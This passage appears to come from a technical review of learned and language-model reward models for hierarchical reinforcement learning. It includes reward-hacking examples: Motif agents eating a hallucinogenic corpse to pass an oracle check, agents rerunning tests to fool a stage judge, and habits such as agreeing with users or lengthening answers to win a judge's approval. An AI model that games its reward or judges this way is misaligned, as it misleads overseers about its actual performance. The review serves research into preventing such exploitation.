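Müller and Kudenko trained a potential on preference labels and tested it against a plain bonus. The labels came from vision-language models, which were given two pictures of a robot arm's surroundings and picked the one closer to a goal described in a sentence. They fit the reward model to these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. Their agent had a single level, so the experiment did not test the learned potential in a hierarchy.

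The comparison with the plain bonus is the most useful part. The plain bonus is the score from RL-VLM-F, added directly to the environment reward. RL-VLM-F is an earlier method that also learns a reward model from a vision-language model's comparisons. Each method was run five times on five tasks.

- With the potential, agents learned faster than with environment reward alone in all five tasks.
- With the plain bonus, they did about as well in two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave.
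- In the other three tasks, pressing a button, turning on a burner and switching on a light, the plain bonus got in the way of learning a good policy.

The labels were only 55% to 75% accurate across the five tasks. Always choosing the first picture would have been right 49.5% of the time, and the labels for two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, were slightly less accurate than that. Agents trained with the potential still did slightly better than those trained with environment reward alone.

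To test how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct labels except at a chosen error rate. They did 20 runs per setting on the door task. Agents learned faster as accuracy rose, with clear gains from 60%. When most labels were wrong, agents learned more slowly at first than they did with no bonus, because the potential led them away from the door.

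Even with every label wrong, though, the agents with the bonus eventually learned the task and overtook those without it. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bonus made agents explore more efficiently, even in the wrong direction. If so, outperforming agents trained on the environment reward alone doesn't prove that a judge's labels were informative. It is better evidence that agents improved as the labels became more accurate.

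Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, come closer to a two-level agent. A language model writes a list of subgoals and, under a separate prompt, rates the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The rating serves as a potential for the low-level policy. Hounwanou et al. claim that the best policy stays the same however wrong the ratings are.

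The claim doesn't hold for the formula Hounwanou and colleagues use. A completed subgoal has a rating close to 1, and the next subgoal's rating might start at 0. The sum collapses only if the bonus for that step uses the new subgoal's rating at the end of the step, which subtracts the credit for the old one. Their formula uses the old subgoal at both ends of the step, so the agent keeps its credit and starts earning again on the next subgoal. If the language model later revises the plan and repeats a subgoal, the agent may be able to earn the same credit twice.

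The paper tests its result on a task with three states. The best policy stayed the same under four potentials, including one with values up to 20 times the environment reward. But the task has a single final state and no change of subgoal, so it couldn't expose the error in the formula. The paper's only training run omitted the bonus, because rating progress would have taken about two language model calls per step. The formula is easy to correct, but whether these ratings speed up learning is still untested.

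### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The theorem is about the best policy, but training may stop well short of it, as it did for Molinghen and Lenaerts's agents when the laser rewards came late. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a fixed potential has the same effect as using it to set the agent's initial value estimates. The agent therefore starts closer to the right values if the potential is good, but has to correct wrong estimates if it is bad.

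The agent can take a long time to unlearn the reward model's errors. Suppose the model has the order backwards and scores A at 1.0, B at 0.7 and C at 0.4. Moving from A to B then lowers the robot's reward by 0.37, while a failed attempt that leaves it in A lowers the reward by 0.10. The direct route is still best, but until the robot has found D, every reward it receives favors staying put. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) address unreliable advice by learning a separate weight for the bonus in each situation. They judge those weights by the true reward the agent later collects.

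Forbes and colleagues found that the drawbacks of guaranteeing an unchanged best policy can outweigh the benefits. In Montezuma's Revenge, they tested several methods that add this guarantee to a curiosity bonus, and none did better than the plain bonus. One method lets the agent collect bonuses throughout an episode and takes them back on the last step. Because of discounting, the penalty for each bonus must grow with the time since the agent received it. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from 1,000 steps earlier requires a penalty of about 23,000, which could easily disrupt learning. The problem would be much smaller for a high-level policy that makes ten decisions per episode, since the penalty would be about 3 at γ = 0.9.

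Forbes and colleagues propose a new method that changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best, and this method beat the plain bonus in the game. However, it relies on the agent's estimates of how much environment reward each action will bring. Those estimates are least reliable early in a sparse-reward task, when the agent most needs the bonus.

For a two-level agent, the bonus preserves the best policy among those that the hierarchy allows, which may be worse than what a single-level agent could achieve. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculate part of this loss for a small grid world with random movement, where each step has a reward of -1. They compare agents that finish every subtask before choosing another with agents that may choose again after every step, giving both the same subtasks.

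| How the high-level policy was trained | Finishes each subtask | Chooses again every step |
|---|---|---|
| To finish each subtask | −12 | −11 |
| To choose again every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent that always finishes its subtasks takes 12 steps on average, even with its best policy. It loses time when a random slip makes another subtask better but it continues with the current one. Letting the agent reconsider its subtask at every step cuts the average to 11 with the same policy and to 8 after retraining. A potential-based bonus would leave all these best policies unchanged. It could help the first agent learn its best policy faster, but that policy would still take 12 steps on average.

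Potential-based bonuses also need an environment reward that distinguishes good policies from bad ones. They can't replace that reward, whereas the learned scores in MENTOR and PIPER do. Without the reward of 1 at D, every policy in the example is worth 0, including the direct route and the loop, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't correct for anything the environment reward leaves out. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching its destination, a reward model trained by someone who dislikes collisions, as in Singh and colleagues' example, could steer it away from walls while it learns. But once it found the best policy, it would take the quickest route, even if that meant scraping along a wall.

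## Language models as judges and as high-level policies

People label preferences slowly, but a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to continue a prompt, can compare hundreds of thousands of pairs if the options are described in words. It can also choose the agent's next skill, because skills, unlike joint torques, have names. In their survey of hierarchical methods, Klissarov and colleagues give "reach the stairs" as an example of a step that people could follow and correct.

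Using a language model as the judge or as the high-level policy does not guarantee a shaping bonus for high-level choices. In two of the systems below, the learned reward trains only the part of the agent that carries out the plan.

### Motif's judge reads game messages

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model's preferences to train a non-hierarchical agent. They tested it on NetHack, a game in which the player explores a newly generated dungeon each time. The game prints a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20% of screens.

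The researchers first collected about ten million observations from agents learning to maximize the game score, and drew 500,000 pairs from them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model then read the two messages in each pair and picked the better one or neither. The researchers prompted it to summarize what it knew about NetHack and analyze both messages before choosing. The default prompt also included a suggestion to favour agents that kill monsters, collect gold or go down stairs.

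In the second stage, the researchers trained a reward model on these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. As in MENTOR, a tie counts as half a vote for each option. In the third stage, a new agent learned from a weighted sum of the environment reward and the model's score, which serves as a plain shaping bonus. The reward model stayed fixed after the second stage. This avoids stale rewards, but the model can't learn about situations that only a better player would reach.

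Before giving the agent the score as a reward, the program sets the lower half of all scores to 0 and divides the rest by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. A message that earns 1 the first time earns 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, so endless repetition adds up to only about 1.2. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops. The learned reward favoured interacting with armour and weapons, but the agent had no actions for using them in that version of the game. The division limits the total reward from a loop, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

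Agents trained only on the learned reward scored higher in the game than agents trained only on the score, and agents trained on both scored highest. Motif's agents sometimes scored twice as high as the agents whose play had supplied the messages. Agents trained only on the score rushed down to levels with monsters they couldn't yet beat, while agents trained on the learned reward fought more and lived longer.

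Motif also helped when the environment gave reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the environment reward alone never succeeded, nor did agents given an added curiosity bonus. Motif's agents made progress even without the environment reward. On the easiest version, reaching the second level, Motif's agents learned faster, but agents with the curiosity bonus ended with a higher success rate.

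Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the reward works partly because it favors events that lead to later progress. Opening a door is useful only for what lies behind it, but the reward model scores the message highly. The agent is therefore rewarded as soon as it opens the door and doesn't have to learn the value of doing so from a distant success.

### Hallucinating the oracle

The hardest task gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Motif's agents, trained on the learned and environment rewards combined, succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level.

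The agents had learned to survive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed it and ate the corpse, which made other monsters appear to them as different creatures. They then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If they survived long enough, it took on the appearance of the oracle. The success check depended only on what the nearby character appeared to be, so the agents received the reward.

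Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward alone had led to the behaviour. The flaw was in the success check, and the learned reward gave the agent the fighting and survival skills it needed to exploit it. A potential-based bonus would not prevent this, because it preserves the optimal policy under the environment reward, which is the same 50 for a hallucinated oracle as for a real one.

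When the researchers stopped counting successes that occurred during hallucination, Motif still solved the task, though less often. When they kept the original success check but reworded the prompt with nearly the same meaning, the agents went down the dungeon and found the real oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximize the game score, so testing a prompt on one task may not show its effect on another.

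### MaestroMotif trains the skills and codes the choices

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) made this method hierarchical. The researchers described five skills in words. The Discoverer explores and collects items, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled pairs of observations separately for each skill, which gave five reward models. The game's messages alone weren't enough to tell the skills apart, so the judge also received the player's experience level, the dungeon level, and what had changed over the previous 100 steps.

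A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes Python code to choose among the skills. One piece of code determines when each skill may start and stop. Another picks the next skill during training, following a rough instruction such as to alternate between the Ascender and the Descender and switch to the Merchant when a shopkeeper is in sight. After training, a user describes a task in words, and the language model writes new code that combines the trained skills.

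MaestroMotif uses the learned reward to train the low-level policy, whereas MENTOR and PIPER use it to train the high-level one. MaestroMotif's high-level policy is a program that receives no reward. The program doesn't learn from experience, so old records of failed attempts can't affect it, but new experience can't correct a bad plan either.

The program affects how well the skills learn. When the researchers trained each skill in separate episodes, most skills failed to maximize their rewards. When the program switched between skills within an episode, the agent first learned to explore and find stairs, which brought it to the shops and altars where it could practise the Merchant and Worshipper skills.

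The table compares MaestroMotif, which had no further training for these tasks, with a single-level Motif agent trained for each task and a language model that picked every basic action.

| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Language model acting directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Reach Delphi, the oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
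| Visit three levels in turn, collect 20 gold, defeat 25 monsters, then quit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% |

The last column suggests that a language model can provide useful comparisons in a game it can't play. The comparison with Motif supports splitting the task into skills, but it doesn't show whether code is a good way to choose among them. Testing that would require a trained high-level policy that chooses among the same five skills.

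### Rewards written as code for both levels

A language model can write the reward directly, without any comparisons, as well as write programs that choose skills. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a description of the behaviour a user wanted and had it write a separate reward function for each level. The high-level policy receives its written reward on top of the environment reward, so the written reward is a plain shaping bonus for high-level choices, though it isn't learned from labels.

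These bonuses are meant to change which policy is best. In one test, a simulated robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The user wants it to alternate between apples and eggs, and to avoid a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. The environment rewards only delivery, so a bonus that left the best policy unchanged could not enforce either preference.

The high-level function takes as input the current state, the subtask the policy chooses, and the previous subtask. Without the previous subtask, it couldn't reward alternating between subtasks unless the state recorded the last item. In the four-room example, such a function could penalize choosing D as the subgoal in room A immediately after a failed attempt to reach D. MENTOR's reward model can't distinguish this repeated choice from the first one, because the state, subgoal and final goal are the same both times.

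GPT-4o wrote eight candidate reward functions for each level, and the program discarded any that contained errors. It trained a low-level policy on each remaining low-level function and kept the policies that completed their subtasks. It then trained high-level policies on top of these and kept the combinations that completed the task. None of these checks tests whether the agent follows the user's wishes, so a function that misrepresents those wishes could still pass.

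For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote a single function of state and action from the same wishes, which the researchers applied to both levels. Among policies that completed the task, the share that fully met the specification was much higher with separate functions:

- 69% against 12.5% in a rescue task, where the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type first and avoid hazards while carrying them
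- 62.5% against 0% with the apples and eggs
- 93% against 10% in making a salad, where the user specified the order of chopping

These samples are small; the 69%, for instance, is nine of 13 policies. A single function could have expressed the rule in the salad task, but it needed to determine from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, which GPT-4o managed only once.

Thirty people recruited online watched videos from the rescue and salad tasks and rated how well the agents followed the instructions, from 1 to 5. For delivering one type of supply first, agents trained with separate functions averaged 4.76, while the comparison agents averaged 2.42. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. Published tests of preference-trained hierarchies mostly lack such human ratings of finished behaviour.

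A written function also has definite values, so unlike a reward model learned from comparisons, it has no unknown additive constant, and the gaps between its values don't depend on a network's range. The prompt includes the approximate size of the environment reward so that GPT-4o keeps the bonus in proportion. However, someone has to put the rule into words, and the function can use only the variables that the environment provides. Someone who can tell which of two subgoals is better but can't explain why can still provide a preference label.

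### Stage rewards in Lean4AgenticRL

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model at both levels. It trains models to fix software and carry out tasks by typing commands. The model first explores the problem and writes a plan with several stages, such as reproducing a bug, repairing it and testing the repair, and then carries out the plan.

Each attempt produces three kinds of reward. The outcome reward is 1 if the finished work passes the task's tests and −1 if it doesn't. Each stage receives 1 or −1 depending on whether it met its conditions. Each step within a stage, usually a piece of reasoning followed by a command, receives 0 or −1.

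Code checks the stage conditions that a program can decide, and a language model judges those that need interpretation. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, combines the results. Language models also translate the plan into formal conditions and decide which steps belong to which stage. Lean can't detect a mistake in any of these judgments, so the reliability of the stage reward depends on the language models.

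When a stage requires repeated attempts to fix a fault and test again, the agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may count these runs as genuine attempts. The step-level reward includes fixed rules against such tricks. They penalize issuing the same command a third time in a row, rerunning a command in the same stage when nothing has changed, and running commands that only wait or print fixed text.

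This lowest-level reward never goes above 0. If each acceptable command earned a positive reward, the agent could exploit the safeguard by issuing more commands.

The outcome and stage rewards combine as follows.

| Outcome | Stage conditions met | Stage conditions not met |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task not solved | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A penalized step earns −1, or −1.2 if its reward was already −1. Stage rewards alone can therefore never make a failed attempt look better than a successful one. The program uses stage rewards only when none of a group of attempts at a task succeeded or at least 75% did. Otherwise, it uses only the outcome reward, since a mix of successes and failures already gives the agent something to learn from.

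Normalization weakens the protection that the small weight on the stage reward seems to offer. Before each update, the program subtracts the average of all the rewards for the same stage across the group and divides by their standard deviation. If every attempt fails and half the steps belong to stages that met their conditions, rewards of −0.8 and −1.2 become 1 and −1. The outcome reward can't distinguish between the steps in this case, so the stage verdicts alone determine which ones the agent learns to repeat, except where the step penalties apply.

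Wang and colleagues tested the penalties by training a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 updates, with and without them. Before training, the model solved 44.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults from real projects. It solved 56.0% after training with the penalties and 49.4% after training without them. Repeated commands increased by 66.8% after training without the penalties and almost disappeared after training with them.

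Training on the outcome reward alone improved the same model for about 15 updates, but by update 20 the model had fallen back to roughly where it started. The full method kept improving it for all 30 updates. The two methods differ in their stage rewards, their step penalties and how the program groups rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stage rewards.

In a longer run with a 27-billion-parameter model, success on TerminalBench-2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 69.6% to 77.3%. However, the stage and step rewards apply only to carrying out the plan. The model learns to write the plan from the outcome reward, so these results don't show how well learned rewards train high-level choices.

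### A judge that predicts a solver's verdict

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, do apply a learned score to the planning side. Their language model translates a planning problem from ordinary language into a formal one, and a conventional program called a solver searches for a plan. In a second role, the same model estimates the probability that the solver will succeed. The reward for the translation is

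reward = solver's result (1 or 0) + λ × estimated probability of success

where λ sets the weight of the estimate. The labels come from the solver, and each one covers a single translation, so there are no comparisons. As in PIPER, the learned score contains no information that the environment couldn't supply. It can still help by separating failed translations that were nearly right from hopeless ones.

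The solver checks the formal problem that the model wrote, which may differ from the one the user described. In the four-room example, the model could turn a request to reach D into a formal problem whose goal is B. The solver would find a plan and report success, and a judge trained on the solver's results would learn to approve the error.

Across four planning domains, the method produced a problem with a valid plan 70.8% of the time, and one that was also faithful to the original request 66.3% of the time. The 4.5-point gap is 6.4% of the solved problems, matching the rate of "semantic drift" that Zhang and colleagues report. LLM+P, an earlier method that prompts GPT-4o for the translation without further training, reached 35.5%. The new method also has a third role, which repairs failed translations using the solver's error messages, so the learned score may account for only part of the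 improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the score's average distance from true correctness is at most the rate at which the solver's verdict is wrong about the original request, plus the judge's average error in predicting that verdict. If the solver's verdict is wrong 10% of the time and the judge's error averages 0.05, the score is off by at most 0.15 on average. Both error figures apply only to what the model currently writes, and they can rise during training if the model finds more translations that satisfy the solver without doing what the user asked.

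### What machine labels leave out

A language model can judge only what its prompt contains. Motif gave its judge only the game's messages, and most screens have none. A person watching the same game could see that the player was surrounded even if no message mentioned it. Before a language model could judge a robot's subgoals, someone would have to put the positions of the robot, obstacles and goal into words or pictures.

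A language model judge may also make systematic mistakes. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages. Collecting 500,000 labels would reinforce that bias rather than average it out.

The user's wishes affect the labels only through the prompt. When the prompt asked for combat, the learned reward favoured attacking the player's pet as well as monsters. The default prompt worked better in this respect. Agents trained only on its reward killed their pet in about 33% of games, though this varied widely between runs. Agents trained on the game score, which rises when the pet dies, killed it in 99%. The language model's labels therefore reflected a common human preference for sparing pets, which the score did not reflect, but this is indirect evidence that the labels agree with people.

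Wang and colleagues measured their judge's errors more directly, but mostly with another language model. Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked 5,912 stage rewards from Lean4AgenticRL and found 4.8% of them wrong, most often because the judge had seen only part of a long record. The researchers reviewed 60 of these rechecks by hand and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, the rechecks could still be wrong up to about 5% of the time, so the judge's true error rate could be about twice the measured 4.8%.

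These checks concern facts, such as whether a repair worked, as do Müller and Kudenko's accuracy figures for vision-language labels. But deciding which of two subgoals is more useful is partly a matter of judgment, and a model's accuracy on facts is a poor guide to whether it will agree with people about that. Zhou and colleagues measured such agreement between MENTOR's script and human annotators. To do the same for a language model, researchers would need the model and people to label the same pairs of subgoals, with at least two people per pair to show how often people disagree.

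## How the high-level policy exploits the reward model

Training moves the high-level policy towards the subgoals that earn the most reward, including any that the reward model overrates. When the policy earns a high score this way without doing what the judge wanted to encourage, it is exploiting the reward model. Researchers also call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

### Three faults that look alike

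A high-level policy can collect more and more learned reward without getting better at the task, for three reasons. The designer may turn accurate scores into a bonus that rewards the wrong behaviour. The reward model may give wrong scores to subgoals unlike those in its training data. Or the model may reproduce its labels, but the judge who gave them favoured what looked good over what was good. The table gives an example of each from the four rooms.

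| Fault | Example | Do more labels from the same judge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Badly constructed bonus | The robot walks between B and C for ever and collects both scores | No |
| Errors on unfamiliar subgoals | The model scores a cupboard that nobody has compared above D | Yes, if they cover the subgoals the policy now chooses |
| Labels that reward appearances | The judge prefers an alcove that looks close to D on the map but has no door to it | No, they make the model more certain of the mistake |

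If the designer uses the scores as a shaping potential on top of the environment reward, none of these faults can change which policy is best, although wrong scores can still slow learning. Wrong scores and misleading labels therefore do the most damage when the scores serve as plain bonuses, as in HhP, or as replacement rewards, as in MENTOR and PIPER.

### Why the top score is usually too high

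Suppose 100 subgoals are equally good, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The policy chooses the subgoal with the highest score, and that score is on average about 0.25 too high. The average overestimate grows with the number of subgoals, from about 0.15 with 10 to about 0.49 with a million.

The policy loses nothing here, because every subgoal is as good as the next. It only looks as if it has improved. If the subgoals' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top score out of 100 is about 0.35 above average, and half of that is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors:

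real share of the gain = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Under this rule, a wider search still finds better subgoals on average, but by less than their scores suggest. The true value can fall as the policy optimises harder only if the errors follow a different pattern. One likely pattern is larger errors on unfamiliar subgoals.

Suppose a high-level policy chooses among 100 subgoals scored by a reward model. Ninety are familiar, with a true value of 0, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.05. The other 10 are unfamiliar, with a true value of −0.2, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.3. A policy that picks at random gets an average true value of −0.02. A policy that always picks the highest score chooses an unfamiliar subgoal about 78% of the time and averages about −0.16. Although the unfamiliar subgoals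 are worse, the model's errors on them vary so much that one of the 10 usually gets the highest score by chance.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models, describes the same process. Strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features can determine the scores of those outputs.

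### Pong without fresh labels

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of this exploitation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained single-level agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using only a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips. They normally collected new labels throughout training, but in one test they collected them only at the beginning, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves endlessly.

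The labels in this test came from a program that compared clips by their true reward. It supplied 5,500 labels in each Atari run and 700 in each robot run, and the researchers averaged results over three runs per game and five per robot. Because the program made no mistakes, the labels can't have favoured clips that only looked good. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player rarely wins a point, which would account for what this model missed.

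A high-level policy could get stuck at an early subgoal. Suppose a robot can choose among subgoals A, B, C and D, but every preference label was collected while it moved only between A and B. The reward model learns that B is better than A, but its scores for C and D are extrapolations. If both scores are lower than B's, the policy keeps returning to B and never finishes the task.

New labels correct overrated subgoals more readily than underrated ones. If the model overrates a subgoal, the policy starts choosing it, the judge soon sees it in a comparison, and its score falls. An underrated subgoal may never come up for comparison.

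### What the judge can't see

Labeling errors are harder to detect when people prefer subgoals that only look successful. Suppose a robot arm has to put a block on a target, and people compare two subgoals in photographs taken from above the table. In one photograph, the gripper hovers over the target and hides it, so people assume the block is underneath. The reward model learns to score hovering highly. New labelers make the same mistake, so the model predicts their labels correctly and a test on those labels doesn't reveal the problem. The low-level policy learns to hover reliably, so its success rate also looks good. Only the environment reward or someone checking the table would reveal that the block never moved.

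Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large joint torques from their simulated robot tasks because a person watching a video can't see torque. This made the tasks a fairer match for human labels, but someone who cared about wear on a real robot would still want to limit torque and couldn't judge it from the videos.

In Q*bert, agents trained on the program's labels eventually did about as well as agents trained on the true score, but an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues, who trained only one agent per game on human labels, suggest that short clips of this game confuse people. The agent's failure shows that the judges had trouble, not that the agent exploited their mistakes.

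The survey of language models lists habits that exploit judges, such as writing longer answers, agreeing with the user and polishing the formatting. For robots, it lists exploiting the camera angle. It also warns that replacing human judges with a language model changes the blind spots without removing them, which is consistent with Llama 2's preference for longer messages in Motif. None of this measures how often people favour appearances when they label subgoals.

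PIPER largely avoids the problem because its labels come from a success check rather than a view of the scene. But a success check can also be wrong. In Motif, agents passed one by hallucinating the oracle instead of reaching it.

### How true reward falls as the learned score rises

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. Because human labels are expensive, they treated the score from a reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the larger one. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A high-level policy might similarly score n candidate subgoals and choose the top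 one.

Both methods raised the true reward at first and then lowered it, even as the learned score kept rising. The researchers fitted a curve to each:

gain from best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the policy. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

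For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n, so each point on the curve corresponds to a number of candidates. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the true reward peaks at a gain of about 0.63 when the program picks the best of about 12 answers. The gain falls back to zero when it picks from about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

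More labels and larger reward models both gave higher true rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy.

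Independent normal errors would have reduced the gain in true reward without reversing it. True reward fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors followed a different distribution or that some other fault was involved.

Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on comparisons and finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them as well. The study measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The hierarchical system DIPPER trains its high-level policy directly on comparisons, so it could be vulnerable too, although the study covered only language models.

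### A newer test of how much the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their argument starts from a policy that has to pick one option from a very large set. The options' true values are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ. A set of M comparisons can include at most 2M different options, and it contains no information about the rest. However well the designer uses the labels, the policy can't do better on average than picking the best of the options that appear in them. This gives

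average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the largest divergence from the starting policy that the designer allows, and p is the share of options that suit the current situation.

Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the ceiling slowly. MENTOR's tests used labelling budgets from about 180 to about 2,800 labels. With p at 1 and no limit on K, the smallest budget would support a gain of at most 3.4σ and the largest 4.2σ, so more than 15 times as many labels would raise the ceiling by about a fifth. The actual ceiling for subgoals is probably higher, because neighbouring points in a room usually have similar values and a comparison that includes one also gives information about the other.

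Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-a-logarithm rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gain. It fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and it held with noisy labels and two optimisation methods.

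The rule implies that a designer should let the policy's distance from its starting point grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of labels. Optimising beyond that can't be expected to find anything better and may start selecting errors.

Both experiments used another reward model as the ground truth, so neither can detect labels that reward behavior for merely looking good. Both also treated each answer to a prompt as a single choice. They are therefore a reasonable guide to one high-level decision, but they don't cover what happens when one subgoal determines where the next decision starts.

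### When a reward counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute for the true reward unhackable if raising the expected return on the substitute can never lower the expected true return. They prove that this is an extremely strict standard. When the agent may use any policy, including those that choose at random, two rewards can meet it only if one of them is constant. (Two rewards that rank every policy in the same order also pass, since no change of policy can raise one and lower the other.)

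Random choices matter because they let the agent blend policies. Suppose there are three policies to start with.

| Policy | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Optimizing the learned reward can lower the true return even though both columns rank the policies in the same order. An agent that follows X 80% of the time and Z otherwise has an average return of 0.8 in both columns. Switching from this mixture to Y raises the learned return to 0.9 but lowers the true return to 0.5. To rule this out, the learned reward must match the sizes of the gaps between policies as well as their order, and comparisons give little information about those sizes.

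Adding a potential-based bonus to the environment reward is unhackable, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. A plain bonus or a replacement reward is almost always hackable. Skalse and colleagues also show that less trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist if the agent can use only a finite set of policies, or only policies that never choose at random. This offers some hope for a high-level policy that chooses from a short list in a fixed way. It doesn't cover MENTOR and PIPER, which both train the high-level policy to keep some randomness in its choices.

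Failing the test means only that some change of policy would raise the learned return and lower the true one. Training may never make that change, and the loss may be small. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition for substitutes that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. The base policy's true reward is the threshold, and a substitute is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less than that. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one.

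In the four-room example, a natural base policy names rooms at random and has an expected environment return of 0.31. A bonus that makes the robot walk between B and C forever is hackable under both definitions, because it reduces the environment return to 0. The one-time bonus that adds a detour through the storeroom is hackable only under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it lowers the return from 0.81 to 0.66, which is still much higher than the base policy's return.

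### What a second level adds

There are several reasons, based on how the systems work, to expect a two-level agent to exploit its reward model more than a single-level agent does. Some of the contributing factors, such as the number of high-level records, were measured, but the amount of exploitation that results was not.

The high-level policy may be able to exploit the reward model mainly because it can propose subgoals the agent has never reached. In Christiano and colleagues' agents, the reward model scored what the agent had observed and done, so the agent had to reach a situation before it could receive a mistaken score for it. HhP, MENTOR and PIPER reward the high-level policy for the subgoal it proposes. In MENTOR and PIPER, the policy can search the whole subgoal space for errors in the reward model, limited only by the measures that keep subgoals reachable.

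If a subgoal consists of six coordinates with ten possible values each, the subgoal space contains a million candidates. If the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score out of a million is inflated only about twice as much as the top score out of 100. In practice, neighbouring subgoals tend to share their errors, which reduces the inflation further. The greater danger is that most of the million candidates are unlike anything in the labelled data, so the errors on them may be much larger.

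The high level also produces little data for correcting those errors. MENTOR often collects just one high-level record per episode, while a single-level agent collects one at every step.

Each mistake also lasts longer than it would for a single-level agent, which can choose a different action at the next step. In PIPER's pushing task, an episode has 50 steps and each attempt at a subgoal takes seven, so one badly chosen subgoal uses up 14% of the episode. In MENTOR, an unreachable subgoal uses up all the remaining steps.

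Finally, the low-level policy changes what each subgoal leads to as it learns, and this can make a reward model's error worse. Suppose the reward model overrates a storeroom that is hard to reach. At first, MENTOR's distance penalty keeps the high-level policy away from it most of the time. But whenever the high-level policy chooses the storeroom, the low-level policy practises getting there. The estimated distance shrinks, the penalty disappears, and the storeroom becomes the most attractive subgoal. PIPER's value term could change in the same way, because it also measures how well the low-level policy does. Neither paper's experiments test for this.

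### Why a hierarchy might help instead

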